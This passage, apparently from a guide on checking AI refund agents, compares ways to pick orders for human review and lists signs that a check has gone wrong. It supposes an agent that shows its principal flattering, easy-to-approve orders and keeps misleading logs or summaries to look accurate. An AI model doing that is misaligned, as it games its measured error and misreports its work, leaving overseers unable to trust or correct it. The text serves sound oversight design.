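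An agent may also benefit from a good result. If its developers reward a low rate of corrections, it can raise its score by showing the principal orders that are easy to approve, without improving its refund decisions. Training could strengthen this habit even if nobody intended it. The active-testing studies didn't examine agents with a stake in their own results, so the case for choosing orders independently of the agent rests on incentives rather than measurements. That case is still strong, because the retailer couldn't tell whether a good result came from good decisions or from a flattering selection of orders.

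**A separate selector** can be another model or a person. It can look for mistakes the agents don't suspect, and it needn't be more capable than they are. In the clothing-image test, the best selector was a random forest, a much simpler model than the network it was testing. Berrada and colleagues also got good results with a small surrogate from a different model family. But somebody has to build and run the selector, and it loses much of its value if it uses the same underlying model or list of readings as the agents. It also needs the original order records, since an agent that writes the summaries can leave out the fact that matters.

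**A random draw** needs no judgement and is the hardest method to influence. Ordinary code can draw orders from the payment records after the agents have made their decisions, so the agents can't take extra care over the ones the principal will see. The drawback is that the principal spends most of their time on obvious cases. Judging thirty orders a week for ten weeks would tire the principal less than judging 299 in a day, provided that the reading doesn't change during those weeks. As with the queries, the principal should judge each order without seeing the agents' verdict.

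**A log of what was left out** takes little effort to keep. For every order, it records whether the order was eligible for review, its chance of selection and the reason for any exclusion. The total should match an independent count. If the payment system shows 10,000 decisions and the log covers 9,500, someone should look at the missing 500 first. But a log only helps if somebody reads it, and an agent that keeps its own log can record a misleading reason. Checking a few randomly chosen excluded orders would test those reasons.

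The retailer's check should rely mainly on the random draw, plus a full review of business accounts. A separate selector is worth adding when mistakes are expensive and the builder has a different model available. The agents may nominate extra orders, but these should be counted separately.

### Signs that the procedure has gone wrong

- The agents do much better on cases they nominated than on random ones.
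- Random orders produce mismatches where all the readings agreed, which points to a missing reading.
- The agents expected far fewer mismatches than the check found. If they put their error below 1%, three mismatches in 60 orders should almost never happen.
- Some orders had no chance of review, or the log and the payment records give different totals.
- One or two heavily weighted orders account for most of the estimated error.
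- The agents changed the reading after the check, and nobody has drawn a new sample.
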